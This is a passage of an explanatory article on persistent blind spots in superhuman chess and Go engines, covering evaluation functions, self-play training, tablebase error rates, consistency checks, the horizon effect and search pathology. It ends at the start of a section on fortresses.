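# Persistent blind spots in superhuman game evaluation functions and their causes

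## How an engine scores a position, and what counts as a blind spot

Computer programs called engines have long played chess and Go better than people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, in 2016. Today's engines are far stronger than either program.

An engine has two main parts. The evaluation function turns a position into a number estimating who will win, without looking ahead. The search plays out possible continuations, applies the evaluation function to the positions it reaches, and works back from those scores to choose a move. Both parts make errors, and most are one-offs that nobody could have predicted by looking at the position. A blind spot is a group of errors that an engine makes repeatedly and confidently in one recognisable kind of position. Engines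 that beat every human in ordinary play still have blind spots, including a few in kinds of position that an amateur judges correctly.

### What the number means

Chess and Go are finite games with no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. In chess that value is a win, a draw or a loss. For most positions, that value is unknown. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares two engines with tablebases, databases that hold the proven result of every position with up to seven pieces. The full game is unsolved, so with more pieces on the board an engine has to estimate. An estimate of 70% is a forecast of how imperfect players would score from the position, because the true value can only be a win, a draw or a loss.

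Chess engines traditionally score positions in pawns. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, so +200 means that White's advantage is worth roughly two extra pawns (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026, *PAWN*). This made literal sense when people wrote evaluation functions by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, added up features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes that sum as v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the features of position s and w lists the weights.

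Stockfish removed its handcrafted function in version 16.1, and the pawn is now mostly a unit for displaying the score, which reflects how often engines win from a position. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) logs a code change of 1 September 2026 that refitted the scale to the results of about two million games between recent versions of Stockfish. A position that used to show about +0.78 now shows +1.00, but the engine plays the same way as before. A commenter on the chess site Lichess gives the rule of thumb that +1.00 means roughly even odds between a win and a draw.

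Not all engines score positions in pawns. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine, outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Subtracting the probability of a loss from that of a win gives an expected result between −1 and +1. This single number loses information, because a dead draw and a wild position that either side is equally likely to win both score 0.

### Two designs

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which is based on minimax. Minimax assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and passes scores back up the tree of moves on that basis. Alpha-beta saves work by skipping branches that cannot change the result. Suppose move A guarantees White +0.3, and the first reply examined to move B brings White down to −1.0. The search can drop B without examining any other reply, because B is already worse than A. This cut is safe, but Stockfish also makes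 riskier ones, such as those that assume passing the turn would be worse than the best available move. That assumption is false in the rare positions where every move does harm.

A raw evaluation is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so at the end of each line a quiescence search plays out the captures before the evaluation function scores the position. Since version 12, Stockfish's evaluation function has been an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network. Sadmine and colleagues describe it as a shallow, four-layer network built for speed on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's result instead of recomputing it. The network's evaluations are crude, but they are fast enough for the engine to search a huge number of positions. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million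 positions a second on the best hardware.

DeepMind's AlphaZero made the opposite bargain, and Leela and the open-source Go engine KataGo follow it. They use a much larger network with two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree built so far, at every step taking the move with the highest

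Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found below that move, p its probability from the policy head, n the number of visits it has had, N the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result enters the averages of every move on the path. At the end the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second where the Stockfish of its day searched 70 million, and Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of their 100 games.

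Minimax and MCTS are prone to different errors. Minimax passes a single score up from the end of a line, so one wrong evaluation can decide the move. MCTS averages evaluations, which reduces the effect of any single error, but also of a single correct refutation until the search has visited it enough times. A move with a tiny p may get almost no visits, however good it is.

### What self-play teaches the value head

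AlphaZero learned from self-play, that is, from games against itself, starting with random weights and the rules. After each game, training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value head's prediction, π is the share of visits the search gave to each move, and p is the policy head's output. The last term only keeps the weights small. The middle term trains the policy head to predict how the search will distribute its visits. This makes the next search more efficient, but it can also entrench a mistake, because a move that gets few visits is given a lower probability and then gets even fewer. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities during self-play.

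The first term matters most for blind spots. Suppose self-play reaches a position n times, with results z₁ to zₙ. The sum of the squared errors (zᵢ − v)² is smallest when its derivative, −2Σ(zᵢ − v), is zero, which happens when v is the average result. Sixty wins, thirty draws and ten losses give a target of 0.5. Exact positions seldom recur after the opening, so in practice the network averages over positions it represents similarly.

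The value head learns the average result of the program's own games, which can differ from a position's true value even when there is no training error. For example, if a position is winning but neither side ever finds the winning plan, and every game from it ends in a draw, the target is 0 and a value head that outputs 0 has no error. The loss also weights positions by how often self-play reaches them. A type of position that never comes up contributes nothing to the loss, so the network scores it by extrapolating from other positions.

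Leela trains on the same principle, though in *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a recent Leela network on a fixed store of earlier self-play games to avoid having to generate new ones. Stockfish is affected too. According to the notes for Stockfish 19, its training data consists of hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Although the two engines search very differently, Stockfish's evaluation is partly a compressed copy of Leela's, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

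### The rules of Go that matter here

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is one of its liberties, and a group with no liberties left is captured and removed from the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties outside it and then play in the eye to capture the group. A group with two eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A stone played in either eye alone would have no liberties and capture nothing, and most rule sets forbid such a move. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, unless it captures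 some of the surrounding stones first.

Much of evaluating a Go position is judging which groups will live, and misjudging one large group can reverse the predicted winner. Silver and colleagues note that liberties depend on adjacent points, which suits networks built from local filters. But whether a long group lives may still depend on stones at its far end.

### How strong the engines are

Players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. That is about 64% of the points for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Magnus Carlsen led the human list at 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Tang and colleagues give Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that Carlsen would score about half a point in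 100 games against Stockfish.

An engine's Elo rating shouldn't be taken quite at face value, because Elo only compares players within one pool, and engines mostly play other engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one chess variant with a shuffled starting position and at 4093 in another. Still, Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger.

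Leela is close behind Stockfish. Monroe and colleagues report that their network design added over 100 Elo and that Leela, using it, won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), beating Stockfish in the final of one. Stockfish still wins the championship's long final matches. In 2026 it beat the engine Reckless for its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela lost the six long finals before that, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each, according to Blass (2026) in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*.

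After eight hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. It then won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, a much stronger successor to that version.

### Four marks of a blind spot

An engine's score can be wrong without amounting to a blind spot. The term here requires four things.

1. The error covers a class of positions that someone can describe in advance, such as fortresses in chess (the weaker side cannot be broken down, whatever the material) or cyclic groups in Go (a chain of stones closes into a loop around other stones). A description lets people build fresh examples and check them.
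2. The engine is confident. A forecast of 55% followed by a loss is no error at all. A forecast of 98%, repeated across a class of positions that are all drawn, is.
3. The error survives added search. This is a matter of degree, since unlimited search would solve any finite game. In practice it means that several times the normal effort leaves the verdict standing.
4. Something other than the engine's own verdict settles the truth: a tablebase, a proof, a short argument about why no plan can work, or a weaker player who can see it.

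Because of the fourth requirement, the known blind spots are only the ones that people had some independent way to catch. When two engines disagree about a position that no human understands, we have no way to tell which is right, so there may well be other blind spots.

### A wrong score, a wrong move and a lost game

An engine can misjudge a position and still play it correctly. It chooses a move by comparing its options, so an error that raises every option's score by the same amount doesn't change its choice. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (My TCEC Experience, 2025) describes two games from the 2024–25 TCEC final that ended in a fortress with queen against rook. In one of them, Stockfish's score showed a win for a while. If the position was a draw whatever Stockfish tried, the false score made no difference to the result at that point. The same error can matter earlier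 in a game, because an engine that scores a fortress as a win may steer into it and pass up a line that really does win.

Sadmine and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it changes the true result from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss. They leave out lost positions because no move there can make the result worse. An engine can therefore score a lost position as winning without making a mistake under this definition.

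A wrong move also may not lose the game, because the opponent has to punish it, and in self-play the opponent has the same network and often the same blind spot. Blind spots hardly affect ratings either. If one turned a win into a loss in one game in a thousand between equal engines, it would lower its engine's rating by about 0.7 Elo, well within the smallest error margin for any engine in Banks's lists, which is 5 Elo.

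## Error rates where the right answer is known

Rare errors barely affect an engine's rating, so measuring how often a strong engine is wrong takes a different kind of test. If both sides played perfectly, every game from the starting position would have the same result. But in self-play White wins some games and Black wins others, as Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. Some of the moves in those games must be mistakes. Researchers can use tablebases to identify which moves are mistakes in positions with few pieces. With more pieces, they can catch errors by comparing an engine's scores for positions that must have the same value.

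### Leela against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings, counting kings as pieces. Like Sadmine and colleagues, they counted a move as a mistake only if it threw away a win or a draw. They kept only won and drawn positions in which the legal moves lead to different results. That left 20.6 million four-piece positions, and Leela chose one move in each.

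They used two networks from the same series: a strong one, rated 3062 in self-play, and an intermediate one, rated 1717 after only 60 updates from random play. Each network played with its raw policy, which means taking the policy head's most probable move without any search, and again with a search of 400 visits. Added up over the six four-piece endings, the mistakes were:

| Network | Raw policy | 400 visits |
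|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network with search was wrong about once in 29,000 positions. More than half of its 714 mistakes came from one ending, king and pawn against king and pawn, and it made none with rook against rook. In the three-piece endings, its raw policy made five mistakes, and search removed them all.

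Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). In a random sample of positions from this ending, the strong network's raw policy was wrong in 1.86% and a 400-visit search was wrong in 0.086%. These rates are about 8 and 25 times the four-piece rates, respectively. But Haque chose an ending known to be difficult, so the increase can't all be attributed to the extra piece.

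The raw policy did worst at distances from mate that are rare among positions in the ending, even when the mate was close. Search fixed the errors close to mate, but some of those far from it remained. A shortage of training examples would explain where the raw policy did worst, but Haque and her co-authors didn't count how often positions at those rare distances came up in self-play.

### When search replaces a good move with a bad one

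Search usually corrects the policy head's mistakes, but it sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one. In the MCTS formula, the term containing the move's probability p shrinks as the move collects visits, so a long search ends up following the average value Q, and whether it helps depends on the value head.

In one queen ending that Haque and colleagues examined, the policy head gave a probability of 10.7% to a move that only draws and 9.7% to the winning move. The value head scored the drawn position at 0.007 and the won position at 0.348, and the search switched to the winning move after a few visits.

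In another position, each side has a king and one pawn. The policy head gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability, while the value head gave a slightly higher score to a king move that only draws. In the long winning line, both pawns promote, and White's new queen then wins Black's with a series of checks. The value head scored the early positions of this line as close to a draw, and its score jumped above 0.99 only near the end of the checks. Leela played the drawing move with searches of up to 1,600 visits and settled on the winning one at about 2,700.

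Those were close calls, but the value head can also make large errors. In a position with a pawn one step from promotion against a rook, it gave 0.91 to a king move that only draws, and 0.85 and 0.39 to the two moves that win. Leela needed about 12,000 visits to switch to a winning move. The worst case in Haque's thesis comes from the five-piece ending. Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 visits, then chose drawing moves until visit 80,187, which is about a hundred times the search it uses for each move in self-play training. A longer win isn't necessarily harder for Leela to find, since it picked a winning move from the start in the longest win of that ending, 131 single moves from mate.

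### Stockfish and Leela side by side

Sadmine and colleagues ran a similar test on Stockfish 15.1 and a newer version of Leela, using 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Error rates varied widely between endings. With bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish spoiled 7.5% of the draws and Leela 3.6%. With queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish spoiled 0.26% of the wins and Leela 1.14%.

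Stockfish made few mistakes in that last ending, but in 87% of them White was attacking Black's only pawn, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Its error rate was therefore about five times as high when the pawn was under attack as when it wasn't. This is odd, because a human player would normally just take the pawn, and in nearly all the other endings both engines did better when the pawn was under attack. This pattern is the closest these studies come to a describable class of errors, but nobody has explained it or shown that it persists when the engine searches normally.

 

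These figures are not a safe basis for ranking the engines. The researchers matched the two engines at a rating of 2850, the highest setting on Stockfish's strength limiter and well below its full strength. Stockfish also has no policy head, so "without search" doesn't mean the same thing for both engines. Leela's results also differed greatly between the studies. With rook against rook, its raw policy made 252 mistakes in the earlier test and 9,150 in this one, over a similar set of positions.

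Searching 400 positions sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four sets that Sadmine and colleagues retested, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 positions is a very small search for Stockfish. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions to play as well as Leela did with 400.

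Tablebase tests only cover positions with seven or fewer pieces, and most games are decided before then. They also count every position equally, including ones that no real game would reach. These studies graded the engine's moves, not its evaluations, so they missed wildly wrong evaluations when the move was right. An engine could shuffle its pieces forever in a won position without being marked wrong, as long as each move kept the win available.

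### Exact answers in Go

Go has no tablebases of this kind, because the board fills up during a game instead of emptying. But some late positions split into local fights that can't affect one another, so a program can solve each fight exactly and combine the answers. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such positions to test KataGo.

On 22 composed problems that White can win by half a point, KataGo's raw policy chose a winning move 58% of the time, and a 100-visit search did so 74% of the time. Larger searches, up to 102,400 visits, didn't reliably do better. In one problem, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits, and its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move.

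These puzzles were built to be hard, and with a margin of half a point, a tiny misjudgement loses the game. On 126 positions taken from perfect play in some of the problems, the 100-visit search was right 98% of the time, though these positions have more winning moves. Husna and Müller report that KataGo does worst on long corridors of similar value, where it often plays a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

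### Catching errors without knowing the answer

A consistency check compares an engine's scores for positions whose true values must be related, even if nobody knows those values. If the scores break the relation, at least one is wrong. Software testers call this metamorphic testing.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela with 400 visits. Leela scores positions from −1 to +1, so a gap of 0.5 is the difference between a dead draw and a position in which its predicted score is 75% of the points.

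| Check | What should hold | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling keeps the score | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | The score barely changes after the engine's own best move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | The score stays the same after the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Swapping the colours keeps the score for the player to move | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

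The board-transformation checks used 200,000 randomly generated positions, and the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Of those 400,000, 0.03% is about 120 positions. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

The rates aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, the researchers took the largest gap among seven altered copies, which raises the failure rate. Mirroring is an easy check for Leela because AlphaZero-style networks receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours barely changes the input.

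Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the boards whose scores changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. With 1,600 visits, 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards it tried had score changes above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

Stockfish failed the same checks. Its gaps exceeded 0.5 in about 1% of the positions from games. Part of that rate comes from converting its scores to Leela's scale, because Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning well before it has found a forced mate.

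### A violated check, step by step

*Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Méndez et al., 2023) had reported many more failures when testing Stockfish 15 at a depth of 10 (ten single moves ahead). *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi et al., 2025) repeated the work and then varied the conditions.

One example comes from a Magnus Carlsen game. At depth 20, Stockfish scored the position at +0.66, a slight advantage for White. Swapping the colours and flipping the board should have given −0.66, the same advantage for Black, but Stockfish returned −2.17, a decisive advantage.

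The test counts a violation only if the gap is too large in both absolute and relative terms. With the sign reversed, the scores to compare are 66 and 217 centipawns. The absolute gap is 151 centipawns, and the relative gap is 151 / (66 + 217), or about 0.53. Both exceed even the loosest limits in the study, 100 centipawns and 0.5. Yet even under stricter limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the scores agreed at every depth from 12 to 19 and again from 25 to 30, so a test at depth 19 would have found no violation.

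On the original positions at depth 10, the colour swap produced violations in 30.9% of cases under the tightest limits and 10.5% under the loosest. Many of those positions were random boards or mating problems. With only positions from real games, the rate under the loosest limits fell to about 1%, and fell further at depth 20. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations always disappeared with a deep enough search.

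Martin and colleagues traced most of the shallow disagreements to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish's riskier shortcuts can give different results when that order changes, unlike safe alpha-beta cuts. When the researchers forced both versions of a board to use matching orders, 95% of the differences on random positions at depth 10 vanished, as did 64% of those on positions from Lichess games. At depth 20, the change eliminated only 10% and 5% respectively, though it reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4 pawns. They call this behaviour a feature of the search, not a bug. A failed consistency check therefore doesn't show that the evaluation function is at fault, and an error that disappears a few moves deeper isn't a blind spot.

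Passing all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks proves even less, because a function that scored every position as 0 would pass them and be useless. An engine that scores a fortress as a win can also give the mirror-image position the same wrong score.

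## How a limited search hides losses just beyond its depth

When a deeper search removes an error, the simplest explanation is that the original search stopped too soon. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion at correspondence chess, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending a search. An engine overlooks events beyond the end of its search. It also plays the line with the best score, and a line can score well just because it delays a loss until after the search has stopped.

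### A small example

Suppose material is level, but Black is attacking a white knight that White can't save. A knight is worth about three pawns. White also has a pawn move that gives check, and Black's only legal reply is to take the pawn. The engine searches two plies (a ply is one move by one player) and then counts the material.

| White's move | Score after two plies | Score after four plies |
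|---|---|---|
| Any quiet move | −3 | −3 |
| Pawn check | −1 | −4 |

Suppose White's knight is under attack and the engine searches two plies. After a quiet move, Black takes the knight and the score is −3. After a pawn check, Black takes the pawn and the search stops at −1, so the engine gives up the pawn. But the knight is still under attack, and Black takes it on the next move, leaving White at −4. A four-ply search includes that capture and avoids the mistake.

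The mistake can repeat. On White's next turn, a two-ply search scores a quiet move at −4 and another such pawn check, if White has one, at −2, so the program plays the check. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, reported programs making this mistake five or six times in a row, until a winning position had become hopeless.

### Quiescence search and extensions

Quiescence search, which plays out the captures at the end of each line, fixes the simplest cases. Without it, a one-ply search will take a defended rook with the queen because it ends before the recapture.

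But quiescence search doesn't save the pawn in the example. When the two plies run out, it is White's turn. A quiescence search lets the player to move decline every capture and accept the current evaluation, an option programmers call standing pat. This assumes that some quiet move will be at least as good. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a guide to Stockfish's code, describes the same rule in Stockfish. White stands pat at −1, even though no quiet move saves the knight.

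In Berliner's classic example, quiescence search misses the loss for a different reason. A black pawn attacks a white bishop. If the bishop retreats, another black pawn advances and traps it, and a three-ply search followed by captures finds that loss. So the program, playing White, first pushes a pawn to attack a black knight. Black does best to take that pawn, the bishop retreats, and the three plies are used up. No capture wins the bishop yet, and the quiescence search looks only at captures, so it misses the quiet pawn advance that traps the bishop. The program therefore scores the bishop as safe.

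Another remedy is to extend the search along certain lines, especially those with checks, because a player can use checks to delay a loss repeatedly. Hyatt (2006) explained in the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?* that an engine can add a ply for every check so that checking no longer uses up the depth. In the knight example, the extra ply covers White's move after the pawn is gone. The quiescence search then starts with Black to move, finds the capture of the knight, and returns −4.

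Richard Greenblatt's influential 1960s program extended each new best line by two plies to test whether its advantage lasted. Berliner objected that this catches only threats one move long. A longer delay could still hide a loss, so he thought moving the horizon could never be enough. He wanted the main search and the final check for quietness to follow the same rules, so that there would be no boundary to exploit.

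He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early or counts one that it can't keep. In one position, White wants a knight on a central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search finds that White can exchange pawns and rooks first, so that the knight arrives on the last ply, and the program makes the exchanges for an advantage that lasts one move. In another position, White can promote a pawn by force after two preparatory bishop moves. A three-ply search can't reach the promotion that way, so the program pushes the pawn immediately and lets Black give up a knight for it. White is still winning, but now has to checkmate with a bishop and knight, which is notoriously difficult.

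Berliner wrongly concluded that programs built this way could never play at master level. Later programs kept the basic design but searched much deeper, which made the horizon matter less without removing it. Mediocre Chess, a chess programmer's guide, explains that the first move of a line rarely forces an error 20 plies later, so the engine usually has time to choose a different line.

### Why depth 30 doesn't mean 30 plies everywhere

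Stockfish reaches great depths partly by skipping moves. *General terms*, a glossary in its documentation, lists several of these shortcuts. Futility pruning drops quiet moves when the current score is so low that a quiet move probably won't raise it enough. Late move pruning drops every quiet move after the first few in the engine's ordering. Late move reductions keep unpromising moves but search them less deeply.

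The search horizon is therefore much farther away along natural-looking moves than along moves the engine ranks low. A sacrifice tends to rank low because it loses material at first, so the engine searches it less deeply, even though its benefit may take a long time to appear. These shortcuts delay the discovery of a good move but don't rule it out forever. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, point out that Stockfish stops applying its pruning rules above certain depths and that reductions matter less as the total depth grows.

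### Short traps in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS has no fixed depth, but it can overlook a move available in the current position. The selection formula gives an unvisited move a bonus of c · p · √N, where p is the probability the policy head gives the move and N is the number of visits to the position. Suppose that c is 2 and that the search initially values the move at 0.2 below the current favourite. The search first tries the move when 2p√N exceeds roughly 0.2, that is, when N exceeds roughly (0.1/p)². This takes about 10,000 visits if p is 0.001, and about a million if p is 0.0001.

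Those visits are counted at the position where the move is available, not at the starting position. If the key move is the opponent's reply three plies down, the whole search may have to be many times larger. One visit to that move may not be enough, because either the value head has to score the resulting position as dangerous or the search has to continue until the loss is plain.

MCTS adds to the problem by averaging the values it finds. Suppose a blunder allows 30 replies. For the player who blundered, 29 of them are worth +0.1 and one is a forced loss, worth −1. Minimax scores the blunder at −1, but an average over equal visits to each reply scores it at about +0.06. MCTS corrects this only as it shifts its visits towards the winning reply.

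In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman tested how well UCT, an early form of MCTS, handles such blunders in chess. They called the position after the blunder a level-k trap if the opponent can force a win within k plies. A full minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the blunder is certain to find the trap. Such traps are common. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions reached after 47 plies had at least one legal move that fell into a trap of level 5 or lower.

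UCT could search as many positions as minimax needed. The table shows UCT's scores on one board for each level. The correct score for the losing move is −1 in every row.

| Trap level | UCT's best move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower each time, but only by a tiny margin at levels 5 and 7. To test whether it had visited the trap too few times, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and allowed ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 3, the score soon fell to −1. At level 5 it stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 UCT found the win in some runs and missed it in others. Nearly 95% of its exploration at level 7 was wasted on positions deeper than the forced win.

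This is only indirect evidence about Leela. UCT has no policy head, and divides its visits among moves based on their average scores and how often it has tried each one. A good policy head would often direct the search straight to the winning reply, and a good value head might evaluate the trap correctly without any search. But when the policy head gives the winning reply a very low probability, this can delay Leela's search of that reply in a way that doesn't happen in UCT. Ramanujan and colleagues expected such traps to be rare in Go, where the outcome usually depends on territory across the whole board rather than on capturing a single piece.

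### Plaskett's Puzzle

Maharaj and colleagues compared Stockfish 14 and Leela on a chess problem that is hard for both kinds of search. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In the main line, White sacrifices a knight, promotes a pawn to a queen, loses the queen almost immediately, and eventually gives checkmate with a bishop. In the original version, Black can escape the mate, though White still wins, and moving one black knight fixes this flaw.

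In the original version, Stockfish's best score at depth 30 was −3.62, a decisive advantage for Black, and the winning first move wasn't among its top five. At depth 39, it scored that move at +5.44. In the corrected version, the checkmate is 29 plies away, but Stockfish found it only at a reported depth of about 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues think the knight sacrifice came late in Stockfish's move ordering, so late move reductions kept cutting how deeply Stockfish searched it.

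Leela searched 60 million positions of the corrected version without finding the mate. Stockfish searched far more, but each position takes Leela much more computation to evaluate. On the hardware that the TCEC used in 2021, Stockfish searched about a thousand positions for each one Leela searched. By that ratio, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power in this test as Stockfish.

The search divided its visits very unevenly. The winning first move, a knight check, received 0.36% of them, or about 216,000, while a knight capture received 92.4%. The policy head had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%, so the capture was about twice as probable but received more than 250 times as many visits. The check's low probability therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. A high value for the capture can't be the main reason either, because the capture had the worst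 score of the six moves that the researchers listed.

Maharaj and colleagues point to another output of Leela's network, which predicts how many moves are left in the game. When every move seems to lose, Leela favours the one that should last longest, which here was the capture. The check also looked bad until the search reached the mate, so no earlier evaluation led the search to visit it more often.

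When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Counting each Leela position as a thousand Stockfish positions, Leela still used more computation, but its network was clearly capable of guiding a search to the mate. Stockfish did better from the starting position because it returns to every first move each time it increases the depth, so it eventually searches even low-ranked moves more deeply. Leela has no such schedule, and it spent almost all of its search on the capture.

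One composed puzzle is not enough to show which design is better at long combinations in general, and both engines are much stronger now.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In some games, more search hurts, even on average, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Researchers call this search pathology. It happens because minimax combines many evaluations, and their errors can build up.

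Suppose every position has two legal moves and the evaluation function scores 10% of positions wrongly, independently of one another. A position with the opponent to move is a win only if both replies leave it a win. The search scores such a position correctly only when both evaluations are right, which happens 81% of the time. It is right more often on lost positions, but in a balanced game the overall error rate rises from 10% to about 12% after one ply and 14% after two.

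Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed the effect in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid filled with random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away. If the last square left is a one, the player who moved last wins. The natural evaluation function counts the ones. Nau looked at positions with 14 moves to go in which one move wins and the other loses. A one-ply search chose correctly 60% of the time, while a 12-ply search did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. This happened even though the evaluation function becomes more accurate towards the end of the game.

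Nau then changed how the board was filled. In the new version, an advantage builds up gradually from move to move, so positions close together in the game tend to have similar values. With 14 moves to go, the same increase in search depth raised the share of correct choices from 88% to 98%. Chess resembles this version. One move usually leaves most of the position unchanged, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, and the errors don't accumulate in the same way.

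That makes pathology rare in chess, but Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in some endgames. It can also occur in MCTS. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move throws away a win. When every wrong move threw away a win, UCT's choices got worse with more search at every setting they tried, but the problem almost disappeared when only half did.

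Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated how often a wrong move in chess changes the winner. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move did so. Such a high rate would favor pathology, but it may be inflated because they treated any score above zero as a win and any score below it as a loss. A drop from +0.1 to −0.1 therefore counted as a change of winner, even though both positions are probably draws. They left open whether pathology occurs in real games.

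A single bad result from a longer search isn't pathology in this sense. In the worst case from Haque's thesis, more search made Leela's choice worse for a long time, but search removed most of the errors across the whole set of positions.

### Telling a search error from an evaluation error

The usual way to tell a horizon error from an error in the evaluation function is to search the same position at increasing depths. With a horizon error, the score changes once the search reaches the decisive event and then stays changed, as when Stockfish's score went from −3.62 to +5.44 in Plaskett's Puzzle. If the evaluation function is at fault, the score stays wrong because the function also gives wrong scores to the positions at the ends of the longer lines.

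If a longer search corrects the score, that is good evidence that the original search was too short. A score that stays wrong is harder to interpret, because the loss may lie slightly deeper or the extra search may have gone to other moves. Leela could have spent millions more visits on the knight capture without searching the check any further.

Playing the suspected line on the board and searching again from each new position can therefore help show whether the search or the evaluation function is at fault. If the score becomes correct partway along, as Leela's did after a single move, the engine can evaluate the later positions but had failed to search them. If the score is still wrong at the end of the line, where nothing remains to be calculated, the fault is in the evaluation function. In a fortress, the score usually stays wrong throughout, because the weaker side can hold out however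 far the search goes.

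## Fortresses and scores that never turn into wins

In a fortress, the side with more material can't make progress, so correct defence draws. Grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson asked other chess programmers for a formal definition in *Formal definition of fortresses*, and listed the usual signs: the stronger side has no useful pawn breakthrough, any pawns it has are stuck, its king has no way in, and the defender always has a harmless waiting move. One of them, H. G. Muller, answered with the rule he uses for tablebases, which defines a fortress as any draw that needs neither perpetual check nor a forced gain of material. His rule sorts positions already known to be draws, so an engine can't use it to determine whether a new position is a fortress.

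### The wrong-coloured bishop

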